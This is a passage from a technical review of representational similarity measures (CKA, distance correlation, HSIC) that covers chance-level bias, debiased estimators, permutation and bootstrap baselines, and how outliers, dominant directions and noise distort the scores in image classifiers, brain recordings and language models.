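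One experiment compared a fixed random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Plain CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while a debiased version stayed at zero. By the formula, the plain score should rise from about 0.07 at 10 columns to 0.71 at 250,000. It can't go much higher because the fixed matrix contributes a factor of √(1,024 / 2,049). The score gets close to 1 only when both matrices have many more columns than rows.

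### Why real activations have a lower chance level

The formula assumes that all features vary equally and independently, but features in a trained network correlate with one another, and a few directions often hold much of the variance. The number of columns therefore overstates the representation's effective dimension.

The *participation ratio* is a common measure of this effective number of dimensions. It is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. Ten equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 10. The earlier example of a dominant component, with one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 1, gives 19² / 109, or about 3.3.

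For any two representations, the average plain linear CKA over all possible shuffles of the rows is exactly

√(PRₓ × PRᵧ) / (n − 1)

where PRₓ and PRᵧ are the participation ratios of X and Y in the sample. To see why, note that the entries of a double-centred table add up to zero, so the off-diagonal entries add up to minus the diagonal total. Shuffling matches each diagonal entry of one table with a random diagonal entry of the other, and does the same off the diagonal. The average sum of products is then the product of the two diagonal totals, divided by n − 1. A table's diagonal total is the sum of its eigenvalues, and dividing it by the root of the sum of squared eigenvalues gives the square root of the participation ratio.

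The random matrices above have a participation ratio of about 446 rather than 4,096, because 500 centred points span at most 499 dimensions. Dividing 446 by 499 gives 0.89 again. Two real layers with participation ratios of 20 would have a chance level of only 0.04 with the same 500 documents. The width of a layer is therefore a poor guide to its chance level unless we also know how the variance is spread. A statistical review, *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013), similarly concludes from an older calculation that, without any association, the RV coefficient is high when samples are small and the data are "very multi-dimensional".

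Plain CKA can rise when a representation gets worse. Noise spread evenly over all directions raises the participation ratio, and with it the chance level. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language model activations, found that adding such noise increased plain CKA but not debiased CKA, although the noise could not have added any meaningful correspondence. A truncation that made activations more erratic could inflate plain CKA in the same way.

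### Brain recordings with matched, shuffled and random rows

Murphy and colleagues also used real data, comparing the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people who had looked at the same photographs. The functional MRI recordings, which track blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels, covered 720 images. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure magnetic fields through sensors around the head, covered 1,854 images. The researchers computed the scores with the recordings in their true order, with the rows shuffled, and with random numbers in place of the recordings.

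| Brain data | Plain CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High | About 0 |
| Real recordings, shuffled | Clearly above 0 | About 0 |
| Functional MRI, true order | Slightly higher than shuffled | Small but positive |
| MEG, true order | Same as shuffled | About 0 |

The shuffled control shows that most of the plain CKA score, and all of it for MEG, was unrelated to which image a person was looking at. Without that control, someone could have concluded from plain CKA that both networks resembled both kinds of recording.

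Murphy and colleagues suggest that plain CKA responds partly to a general pattern of brain activity, since shuffled recordings and random numbers gave different scores. A simpler explanation is that they differ in participation ratio. Voxels correlate with one another, so a real recording has fewer effective dimensions than a same-sized table of random numbers, and its chance level is lower. Shuffling the rows preserves these correlations. The researchers also generated random numbers with each voxel's mean and standard deviation, and these scored the same as ordinary random numbers. This is consistent with the simpler explanation, because matching voxels one at a time doesn't reproduce the correlations between them.

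Chance levels also distort comparisons between brain regions. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average and one face-selective area had 112. Only debiased CKA recovered a pattern known from earlier studies, in which early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers.

### Debiased estimators

The obvious remedy is to leave out the diagonal. That isn't quite enough, because double centring subtracts row and column means that themselves include the diagonal entries. The debiased estimator of HSIC first sets the diagonal to zero and then uses slightly different divisors for the centring. For two different inputs i and j, the new entry is

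K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (sum of row i) / (n − 2) − (sum of column j) / (n − 2) + (sum of all entries) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

and the diagonal stays at zero. The estimate is the sum of K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ over all pairs, divided by n(n − 3), so it needs at least four inputs. It is equivalent to averaging only over terms in which no input appears twice in the role of two different inputs. Debiased CKA normalises this estimate in the same way as plain CKA.

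Song and colleagues derived the estimator for HSIC, and Székely and Rizzo derived the form above for distances in their paper on partial distance correlation. If the tables hold Euclidean distances, the same steps give a debiased squared dCor. The off-diagonal entries in each row of the new tables sum to zero, so both scores average exactly zero over all shuffles, whatever the participation ratios.

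In the five-point example, x was (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and y was x squared. Plain dCor squared was 0.27, against an average of 0.42 over all pairings. The debiased entries are:

| Pair of x values | Entry for x | Entry for y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −1 | −4/3 | 1 | −4/3 |
| −2 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 and 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2 and 2 | 2/3 | −3 | −2 |
| −1 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 2/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
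| −1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −4/3 | 1 | −4/3 |

The products add up to −4. The squares add up to 16/3 for x and 18 for y, so debiased dCor squared is −4 / √96, or about −0.41.

A population's dCor squared can't be negative, so −0.41 is a poor estimate. The negative value means these five pairs agree less than a random pairing of the same values does on average. With so few points, an estimator that is right on average can be far off in any one sample. A negative value also has no real square root, so papers that use the correction should report debiased dCor squared rather than debiased dCor.

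The debiased scores are still slightly biased, because the estimates of HSIC and of squared distance covariance are unbiased but a ratio of unbiased estimates usually isn't. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They study a related quantity that does have one, the squared distance between the two centred tables without normalisation, but it depends on the scale of the activations. For CKA, the correction usually removes much more bias than it leaves.

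### Distance correlation with many features

Plain dCor has the same problem as plain CKA, but more severely. In *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, Székely and Rizzo (2013) showed that for a broad class of independent data, including normal data, the plain score tends to 1 as the number of features grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. In their example with 30 inputs and independent uniform features, the plain score was 0.43 with one feature on each side and above 0.999 with 4,096. The debiased score stayed between −0.12 and 0.12 at every width they tried, up to 16,384 features.

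The chance level of dCor squared is higher than that of linear CKA because the diagonal of the centred distance matrix stands out more than that of the centred Gram matrix. In the random example with 4,096 features, different documents are about 90 units apart, while each document is 0 units from itself. After centring, the diagonal entries of the distance matrix are about 128 times the typical size of the others, compared with 64 times in the Gram matrix. For such data with P features and N inputs, the chance level of dCor squared is therefore roughly 4P / (4P + N), which is 0.97 for 500 inputs. A paper that reports plain versions of both scores could find dCor squared well above CKA for this reason alone.

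Székely and Rizzo also showed that, for independent data with many features, the debiased score has a standard deviation of about 1 / √(n(n − 3) / 2), which is 0.05 for 30 inputs and 0.003 for 500. This result relies on limit theorems for sums over many features. When a few directions dominate a layer, the standard deviation can be much larger, and shuffling the rows is a safer way to estimate it.

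With many features, dCor can also lose its sensitivity to nonlinear dependence, even after debiasing. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* for the case where the number of features grows while the number of inputs stays fixed or grows more slowly. The debiased squared distance covariance then approaches a constant times linear HSIC, which is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of X and every feature of Y. If X and Y depend on each other but no feature of one correlates with any feature of the other, the distance correlation test ends up with no more power than guessing. HSIC with nonlinear kernels behaves in much the same way.

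The proof starts from the fact that distances become nearly equal in high dimensions. Let τ² be the average squared distance between two inputs, and let L be the relative deviation of one squared distance from that average. Then

distance / τ ≈ 1 + L / 2

when L is small. Over such a narrow range, taking a square root is almost the same as applying a straight line, so a table of distances carries the same information as a table of squared distances. Since squared distances lead to linear CKA, debiased dCor squared and debiased linear CKA should nearly coincide on data of this kind, even though the plain versions don't.

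Zhu and colleagues assume that the features of each representation depend only weakly on one another, so how well their result applies to a real layer depends on the layer's effective dimension. For normally distributed activations, the standard deviation of squared distances is √(2 / PR) times their mean, where PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. The standard deviation is 10% of the mean when PR is 200 and 100% when PR is 2. dCor can therefore provide information beyond linear CKA mainly in layers where a few directions hold most of the variance or where the inputs form well-separated clusters.

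Zhu and colleagues propose adding up the distance covariances of all pairs of individual features instead, which had much more power in their simulations. This suits data in which each feature has its own meaning, but it suits neural networks less well because the sum changes when the activations are rotated.

### Recording only some of the neurons

Plain scores come out too high when there are too few inputs, while having too few neurons makes debiased scores too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) analysed the second error in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. It matters most to neuroscientists, because their electrodes record from only a tiny fraction of the cells in a brain region.

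The numerator of CKA compares neurons from one system with different neurons from another. The denominator compares each sample of neurons with itself, so it includes every neuron's match with itself, and those terms are always positive. They make the denominator too large. If neurons are a random sample and all vary equally, then

average debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γₓ − 1) / Qₓ)(1 + (γᵧ − 1) / Qᵧ))

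where Qₓ and Qᵧ are the numbers of neurons sampled, and γₓ and γᵧ are the participation ratios of the complete populations. With a participation ratio of 300 and 200 sampled neurons on each side, the divisor is 1 + 299/200, or about 2.5. Two perfectly aligned populations then score about 0.40.

The correction that Chun and colleagues propose leaves out terms that pair a neuron with itself, just as the earlier correction leaves out terms that pair an input with itself. In simulations with a true CKA of 1, it recovered the right value even from small samples of neurons. They then used recordings from two monkeys, with about 1,000 electrodes in each. They split the electrodes in one brain region into two separate groups, which should match perfectly on average. Plain and debiased CKA both fell well short of 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the new estimator stayed close to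 1.

Adding inputs doesn't reduce the error caused by sampling only some of a network's neurons, and can increase it. *Spectral analysis of representational similarity with limited neurons* compared two similarly trained image networks, treating one as a brain from which only some neurons could be recorded. With the number of neurons fixed, plain CKA fell further below its true value as the number of images increased from 50 to 500.

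Chun and colleagues also point out that the number of sampled neurons still affects debiased CKA whenever there is some real similarity to measure. The effect did not appear in Murphy and colleagues' test with random matrices, where debiased CKA stayed at zero however many columns the matrices had, because the true score was zero and zero divided by 2.5 is still zero.

This problem does not arise when a researcher records all 4,096 units of a layer, because the inner product between two documents is then exact rather than an estimate from a sample of units. The problem returns if the researcher saves only a random subset of units to reduce storage. A comparison of whole and truncated documents would normally use the same subset for both, so the numerator, like the denominator, would include terms that pair each neuron with itself, and the formula above would no longer apply.

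### How many inputs are enough

The number of inputs needed varies by layer, because the chance level depends on the participation ratio and the sampling error depends on how varied the inputs are. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on subsets of ImageNet, using between 1 and 40 photographs from each of its 1,000 classes. Most versions of CKA stopped changing noticeably at 10,000 images, but RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth of 0.2 needed 30,000.

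They also drew 500 random subsets and recomputed the scores between six of the models. Linear CKA scores hardly changed across subsets of 10,000 images. Scores with the narrow RBF kernel varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images, because the kernel gives weight only to close neighbours and each score therefore depends on fewer pairs of images. The 10,000 figure comes from diverse photographs and isn't necessarily the minimum for other data. A few hundred documents may be enough to show that a score is well above chance, but detecting a small difference between two scores could take far more.

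Large samples bring back the memory problem. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, avoided it by splitting the inputs into small batches. They computed the three debiased HSIC values in each batch, averaged each value over all batches, and then took the ratio of the averages. They used batches of 256 inputs, for which a table takes up only about half a megabyte, and went through the test set ten times, with new batches each time.

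Nguyen and colleagues proved that this minibatch CKA converges to the value for the full dataset. The result depends on the debiased estimator, whose average doesn't change with the batch size. With plain HSIC, every batch's estimate would include the chance level of a 256-input sample, and averaging over more batches wouldn't remove it. Averaging separate CKA scores from each batch would also be inaccurate, though less so, because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. Squared distance covariance is a form of HSIC, so the same method works for dCor squared.

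### Running a permutation baseline

A permutation baseline shows what a score would be if the rows did not correspond. Unlike a formula, it needs no assumptions about how the features vary, and it works for any similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set out a version that goes as follows:

1. Compute the score for the true pairing.
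2. Shuffle the rows of Y, leave X alone, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, for example 999.
3. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the true one, add 1, and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value.
4. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the true one. For a 5% test with 999 shuffles, the 950th lowest is the threshold that a score has to exceed.

The added 1 counts the true pairing as one of the possible pairings, so the p-value can never be zero. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. Gröger and colleagues also set scores below the threshold to 0 and rescale the rest so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score is still 1.

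Shuffling the rows of Y only reorders the rows and columns of its distance table, so the program doesn't have to recompute any distances. The denominator of the distance correlation doesn't change either. *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (2019) notes that distance covariance and distance correlation therefore have the same permutation p-value. In *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation*, Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025) checked the dCor test on pairs of independent single variables from 15 combinations of distributions, with 50 to 10,000 observations. Its false positive rate was close to the intended 5%.

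If a researcher compares many pairs of layers and reports the highest score, each shuffle has to include the same search, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Two networks with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs to compare. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle the inputs, score every pair of layers, and keep the maximum, which gives the distribution of the maximum under chance.

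The p-value is rarely informative for whole and truncated documents, because they are almost never independent and any relation becomes significant with enough documents. The size of the shuffled scores is more useful. A plain CKA of 0.95 means much less if shuffling the documents gives 0.90 than if it gives 0.05.

An ordinary shuffle also doesn't show whether two representations match on individual documents or only on something coarse, such as topic or length. Shuffling only among documents of the same topic and similar length gives a stricter baseline. Partial dCor is an alternative meant to control for a third variable, but Kontemeniotis and colleagues found that its test failed in all 15 of their combinations when they added the third variable to two otherwise independent ones.

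### Bootstrap intervals

A permutation baseline gives the range of scores to expect when X and Y are unrelated, but not the uncertainty of an observed score such as 0.7. That uncertainty is usually estimated with the bootstrap, which draws 500 documents at random with replacement from the original 500, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. Each draw has to take a document's rows from X and Y together to keep them paired. The bootstrap resamples documents rather than table entries because the 499 entries in a document's row of the table all depend on that document.

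Bootstrapping inflates debiased CKA and dCor scores because drawing with replacement puts some documents into the sample more than once. Two copies of a document match perfectly in both tables, and these matches lie off the diagonal, so the debiased estimator doesn't remove them. A resample of n documents contains on average n − 1 such entries, almost as many as there are on the diagonal. The resampled scores therefore regain most of the bias that the correction removed. With the random matrices of 500 rows and 4,096 columns, debiased CKA is about 0, but its bootstrap scores would centre near 0.89. The effect is small if the participation ratios are far below the number of inputs.

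Drawing random halves of the documents without replacement avoids the duplicates that the ordinary bootstrap produces. For a score that averages over many documents, the standard deviation across random halves is approximately the standard error of the score for the full set, because halving the sample size doubles the variance and sampling without replacement halves it again. The score should be debiased, because the chance level of a plain score roughly doubles when the number of documents is halved.

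When the neurons are also a sample, the resampling has to include them. Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling inputs and neurons at the same time for their distance between centred tables. They proved that the error in this distance shrinks at a rate that depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons, but not on the dimension of the input space, so high-dimensional inputs such as natural images or documents do not by themselves rule out a good estimate. They warn that the bootstrap becomes unreliable when the distance is zero or close to it, and suggest a permutation test in that case. Debiased HSIC has the same difficulty when the representations are unrelated, so a permutation baseline is the better way to check whether a low CKA differs from chance.

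A comparison of two conditions, such as removing the beginning and removing the end of each document, should use the same random halves of the documents for both. The two scores then tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them is often much more certain than either score alone. The intervals for the two scores can overlap even when the same condition scores higher on nearly every half.

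## Outliers, dominant directions and deliberate changes to the scores

A CKA or dCor score can be well above chance and precisely estimated but still depend on a handful of inputs or directions, because the largest entries in the tables affect the score most. If the most extreme inputs are arranged the same way in X and Y, the score is close to 1 almost regardless of how the other inputs are arranged. Changing only the arrangement of the extreme inputs can lower the score to chance level. Researchers have produced both effects by altering activations in known ways and recomputing the score.

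### Moving some of the points far away

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of activations, made a copy, and moved some of the points in the copy by the same vector. Let X hold the original vectors, centred, and let S be the subset that stays in place. Every other vector moves a distance c in one direction. They proved that as c grows without limit, linear CKA between X and the altered copy tends to

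ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

- ρ is the fraction of points that stay in place.
- m is the mean of those points in X. Since X is centred, ‖m‖² is the squared distance between the centre of S and the centre of the whole set.
- The mean of ‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the vectors in X.
- PR is the participation ratio of X.

If 10% of the points stay in place, ‖m‖² is 0.2 times the mean squared length, and the participation ratio is 25, then the limit is 1/9 × 0.2 × 5, or about 0.11, whatever the direction of the move.

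As c grows, almost all the variation in the copy comes from whether a point moved. Linear CKA therefore approaches the value it would have if the copy had a single feature, equal to 1 for points that moved and 0 for the others. This limit is low unless that split was already a major part of the structure of X. Moving 10% of the points gives the same limit as moving the other 90%, because only the displacement between the groups matters.

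Davari and colleagues tested this with 10,000 random points from a unit cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 from a second cube centred 1.1 units away. They moved the second cube up to 50 units in a random direction. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2; its limit under the theorem is about 0.11. RBF CKA fell similarly when the bandwidth was the median distance or half of it.

Shifting the second cube by only about 5 units roughly halves linear CKA, although two points in the same cube are typically 13 units apart. The shift has a large effect because it is all in one direction, while the 13 units are spread over 1,000 directions, and linear CKA gives disproportionate weight to directions with high variance.

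RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance didn't change after the move, but this doesn't show that it is robust. At that bandwidth, the kernel value for two different points in the original data is about 4 in a million, which is so low that unrelated data also scores close to 1.

Davari and colleagues consider the low scores counterintuitive, because each cube keeps its internal arrangement and a flat boundary still separates the two. But the distances between the cubes change, and CKA is meant to measure such changes. Davari and colleagues point out that the move has no effect on a network if the next layer's weights are all orthogonal to the direction of the move. Otherwise, the move changes the inputs to the rest of a network with fixed weights, and a low score is a reasonable warning.

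Truncation could produce a similar shift. Suppose 50 of 500 documents end in a line break after truncation, and the activations at line breaks are far from those at ordinary words. Linear CKA could then be low even if the other 450 documents kept exactly the same arrangement.

### A single outlier

If only one point moves, the limit becomes

‖x‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR / (n − 1)

where x is the point's original position. For a point of typical length, 500 documents and a participation ratio of 20, this is about 0.009. Averaged over every choice of point, it equals the average score over all shuffles of the rows when one representation has a participation ratio of 1. One sufficiently distant outlier therefore reduces plain linear CKA to chance level, even though 499 of the 500 documents haven't moved.

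However, the outlier has to move about 14 times the typical vector length to halve the score in this example, and about 59 times that length with 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25. The required distance grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Davari and colleagues also tried both kinds of move on real activations. They used a nine-layer image classifier and 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At the last layer before the output, they moved the activations of one class in a direction that kept them on the correct side of the boundaries between classes. Linear CKA fell to about 0 within a short distance, although the same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving a single image's activations also lowered the score, but they had to be moved much farther.

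### Changing CKA while keeping accuracy

Researchers often display the CKA scores between every pair of layers in a network as a heat map. Davari and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier so that its scores would form heat maps they had chosen in advance. The training objective had one term for matching the original network's outputs and another for matching the chosen map. They reduced the weight on the second term whenever validation accuracy fell too far.

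| Map they trained towards | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Researchers could make a network's similarity map resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while accuracy stayed above 85%. In another test, they altered wide networks to produce the similarity maps of a narrow one. The wide networks' accuracies were then between 93.2% and 94.1%, compared with about 93.8% before.

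The objective did not specify how the activations should change. In the network whose layers were all similar to one another, training had moved part of one class far from everything else, much as in the theorem.

These experiments show that networks with nearly the same accuracy can have very different CKA maps, but not that ordinary training produces such differences, since the maps came from optimising CKA directly. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications, and they don't intend to cast doubt on linear CKA in general. They advise particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with downloaded models, and recommend using several similarity measures.

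### Dominant inputs and block patterns

Ordinary training can produce extreme activations too. In the 2020 study that introduced minibatch CKA, Nguyen and colleagues found that wide and deep image classifiers contained large blocks of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations according to linear CKA. The layers in a block shared a dominant first principal component, and removing it greatly reduced their similarity by this measure.

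Two networks trained from different random starts both had the blocks, but the representations inside one network's block were very different from those inside the other's. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, explained this by looking at where each image fell along the first component. Most images were close to zero, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median.

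These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture. Their activation vectors were unusually long and pointed in similar directions. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white one had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the 10% most dominant images from the evaluation data and recomputed the maps. The blocks disappeared in all three networks they tested, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. The original scores correctly reflected that the layers all separated the dominant images from the rest, but they gave almost no information about how the layers represented the other images.

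When the first principal component in each of two layers holds nearly all the variance, linear CKA is close to the squared correlation between the two components. Layers of one network score near 1 if the same images dominate both components. Layers of separately trained networks could score low because different images dominate, for example if one network responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones.

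The networks didn't need this component to be accurate. Nguyen and colleagues penalized it during training whenever it explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, for instance from 74.1% to 75.1% for a 218-layer network on a 100-class task. Separately trained networks also became more similar to one another. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the penalty may have had other effects, so the loss of the blocks may not explain the gain in accuracy.

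### Very large activations in language models

Language models often have massive activations, a few features with values far above the rest. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found them in all five models they examined in *LastOPD*, a study of how to train a small model to imitate a larger one. The largest feature's average absolute value was 32 to 83 times that of the median feature.

One comparison of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the larger Qwen3-4B used one row per token from 200 texts. The middle layers had a linear CKA of up to 0.99 before any imitation training, although the two models scored 24.5% and 82.9% on a mathematics test. CKA also barely distinguished one middle layer from another, averaging 0.98 across the whole region.

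A single feature can dominate linear CKA. Suppose a layer has 2,560 uncorrelated features, and one has a standard deviation across tokens 50 times that of each of the others. Its variance is 2,500 times theirs, which is about half the total. But linear CKA depends on squared variances, and this feature accounts for more than 99.9% of their sum. Two such layers that agree only on this feature would have a linear CKA above 0.999.

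Centring removes whatever is constant across inputs, so a feature that is always 5,000 has no effect on the score. A large feature can dominate the score only if it varies, for example if it is 5,000 at some tokens and near zero at others. The influence of massive activations may therefore depend on whether the rows are all tokens, only last tokens, or averages over documents.

Yang and colleagues recomputed the scores without the 1% of features that had the largest average values (20 of 2,048 in the small model and 25 of 2,560 in the larger one). The best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth in the two models, but the match was still far from complete. Eleven consecutive layers of the larger model weren't the best match for any layer of the small one, and the last layers had a CKA of only 0.38.

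The removed features may matter to the models. Yang and colleagues also left them out of the loss when training the small model to match the larger one's activations at every layer. This method worked badly even with the features included, giving a final mathematics score of 11.3%, and without them the score was 5.6%. Removing the features also didn't make CKA a reliable guide to ability. Of two small models trained in other ways, the one that scored 59.0% in mathematics had a slightly lower last-layer CKA with the larger model (0.546) than the one that scored 53.4% (0.570).

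### Irrelevant noise

Adding noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can also lower CKA, by an amount that depends on how the noise is spread. Suppose Y contains everything in X plus independent noise in other dimensions, and let r be the total variance of the noise divided by that of the signal. With unlimited inputs,

linear CKA = 1 / √(1 + r² × PR of the signal / PR of the noise)

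A single erratic feature can lower linear CKA far more than the same amount of noise spread across the whole layer. For example, if a signal has a participation ratio of 20 and the added noise has the same total variance, linear CKA between the signal with and without the noise is 0.998 when the noise is spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions, but 0.22 when it is all in one dimension.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network, so they needed a penalty on similarity. With linear CKA as the penalty, a network could keep the reference solution and reduce the score just by adding large irrelevant activity. They derived that when this noise is much larger than the signal and has many more dimensions than there are inputs, plain linear CKA falls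 to at most about √(k / P), where k is the number of signal dimensions and P is the number of inputs. For 20 dimensions and 500 inputs, this bound is about 0.2.

This value is the chance level for a signal with k equal dimensions and noise that fills the space available to P inputs. Strong noise therefore moves the plain score towards this level, from above or, as in the earlier experiment on generated tokens, from below. It moves a debiased score towards zero.

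Qian and Pehlevan also state that RSA with uncentred squared distances falls to the order of 1/P. This appears to be a slip, because the expression they derive is the average entry of X's distance table divided by its root mean square entry, which doesn't shrink as P grows.

Linear prediction of the clean representation from the noisy one stays perfect throughout, because the signal is still linearly readable. Qian and Pehlevan therefore used prediction in that direction as their penalty. A similar check would help with truncated documents, since it can show that a low CKA comes from added variation rather than from lost information. The check needs separate test data, because a regression with more features than inputs can fit any training data.

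### Whether distance correlation is safer

dCor uses distances without squaring them, so a far-away point should affect it less than linear CKA. Some papers have credited dCor with natural robustness for this kind of reason. Leyder, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Is Distance Correlation Robust?*, found that it is robust by one standard criterion and not by another.

The *influence function* measures how much a statistic changes, per unit of contamination, when a vanishingly small fraction of the data is placed at a chosen point. For dCor, it stays bounded however far away the point is. Leyder and colleagues proved that it is also bounded if the distances are raised to a power below 1, but can be unbounded for any power above 1, including the power of 2 that corresponds to linear CKA.

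The *breakdown value* is the smallest fraction of the data whose replacement can make a statistic useless. For dCor it is 1/n, which is effectively zero. Even if two variables are independent, replacing one observation with (s, s) brings dCor as close to 1 as desired when s is large enough.

The two results are compatible because the outlier adds about 4s²/n² to the squared distance covariance of each variable with itself. This term quickly becomes negligible as the sample grows with s fixed, but it grows without limit as s increases with the sample fixed.

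Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data*, showed that with 100,000 observations, a single outlier can raise dCor between independent variables from about 0 to nearly 1, or lower it between identical variables from 1 to nearly 0. But by the approximation above, the outlier must be about 32,000 standard deviations away in both variables to raise dCor squared from 0 to 0.5, while about 490 are enough for linear CKA.

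A permutation test doesn't protect distance correlation from outliers. In simulations by Leyder and colleagues with 200 independent observations, a single distant outlier made the test reject independence far too often. Shuffling usually separates the outlier's two coordinates, so almost every shuffled score is lower than the original.

Davari and colleagues' theorem covers only linear CKA, but a similar argument works for dCor. The following derivation isn't from their paper or from Leyder and colleagues. As before, let S stay in place while the remaining points, T, move a distance c. When c is very large, every distance between S and T is approximately c, and distances within each group don't change. Dividing the table by c has no effect on dCor, and leaves entries near 1 between the groups and near 0 within them. Squaring zeros and ones changes nothing, so linear CKA has the same table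 for the altered copy. The limit is

dCor² → ρ(1 − ρ) × (2d_ST − d_SS − d_TT) / V

Here d_ST is the average distance in X between a point in S and a point in T. d_SS and d_TT are the average distances within S and within T, including each point's zero distance to itself. V is the root mean square entry of the double-centred distance table of X. Replacing all the distances with their squares gives Davari and colleagues' formula.

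The expression in brackets is small when the two groups overlap in X, so moving one of them far away lowers dCor as well. If the distances in X are all nearly equal, as is common with a high participation ratio, the limit of dCor squared is about the same as that of linear CKA. In the earlier example, where the limit of linear CKA was 0.11, dCor squared would also end up near 0.11, and dCor near 0.33.

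dCor is considerably safer against a lone outlier. With 500 documents, normally distributed activations and a participation ratio of 20, a point has to move about 74 times the typical vector length to halve plain dCor squared, compared with 14 times for plain linear CKA. The required distance grows in proportion to the number of documents for dCor, and only with its square root for linear CKA.

Debiasing also reduces the effect of an outlier. Moving one point by a large distance R adds about R to every distance in its row and column, and debiased centring removes this addition. The remaining effect is bounded, so one outlier can't dominate debiased dCor squared, however far away it is. For debiased linear CKA, the part of the effect that grows with R² disappears, but a part that grows with R remains if the other points vary along the direction of the move.

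This protection doesn't extend to groups of outliers. Two outliers in the same place are far from everything else but close to each other, and debiased centring doesn't remove that pattern. Nguyen and colleagues used debiased CKA for their maps and still found blocks, because each network had many dominant images.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest check is to plot the lengths of the centred activation vectors and look at the inputs that produce the longest ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that length correlated strongly with position along the dominant component. But a group can shift together without its vectors becoming unusually long. In the two-cube example, the 5-unit move that halves linear CKA lengthens the typical vector by only about 4%. The participation ratio is worth checking too, because the same move reduces it from about 940 to 160.

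Another option is to remove the most extreme inputs and recompute the score. This changes the population the score describes, and the extreme inputs may be genuine. Leyder and colleagues found examples in a study of 38 leukaemia patients. For one gene, four patients with extreme values all had the same type of leukaemia. The relation between the gene and disease type was highly significant, but removing these four patients made it insignificant, even though their measurements may well have been correct. For another gene, one patient with an extreme value hid a relation that appeared when that patient was removed. Reporting the score with and without the extreme inputs avoids having to decide which is right, provided the rule for removal doesn't depend on the scores.

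Leyder and colleagues propose transforming each variable before computing dCor. Their transformation places every value on a pair of ellipses, so that extreme values end up back near the centre. Because different values still go to different points, a population dCor of 0 still implies independence. In simulations with 500 observations, clusters of outliers barely affected the result. However, the transformation makes dCor less sensitive to dependence that exists mainly among extreme values. It also treats each variable separately, so if it were applied to every feature of a layer, rotating the activations would change the score. Removing the largest features, as Yang and colleagues did, has the same drawback.

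Nguyen and colleagues tried a cosine kernel, which scales every activation vector to length 1. This removes differences in length but not in direction, and the dominant images still formed a separate group because their vectors pointed in similar directions. An RBF kernel limits the effect of large distances, but the large blocks in the maps could still appear, depending on the bandwidth. Without the dominant images, the maps had no large blocks under any of the kernels.

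Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) proposed a more local measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*. For each input, MKA keeps only the k nearest neighbours and gives closer ones a higher similarity. It then scales the similarities so that every row of the table has the same total, which gives an outlier's row no more weight than any other. An outlier is also rarely among the nearest neighbours of other inputs. MKA centres only the rows and then compares the two tables in the same way as CKA.

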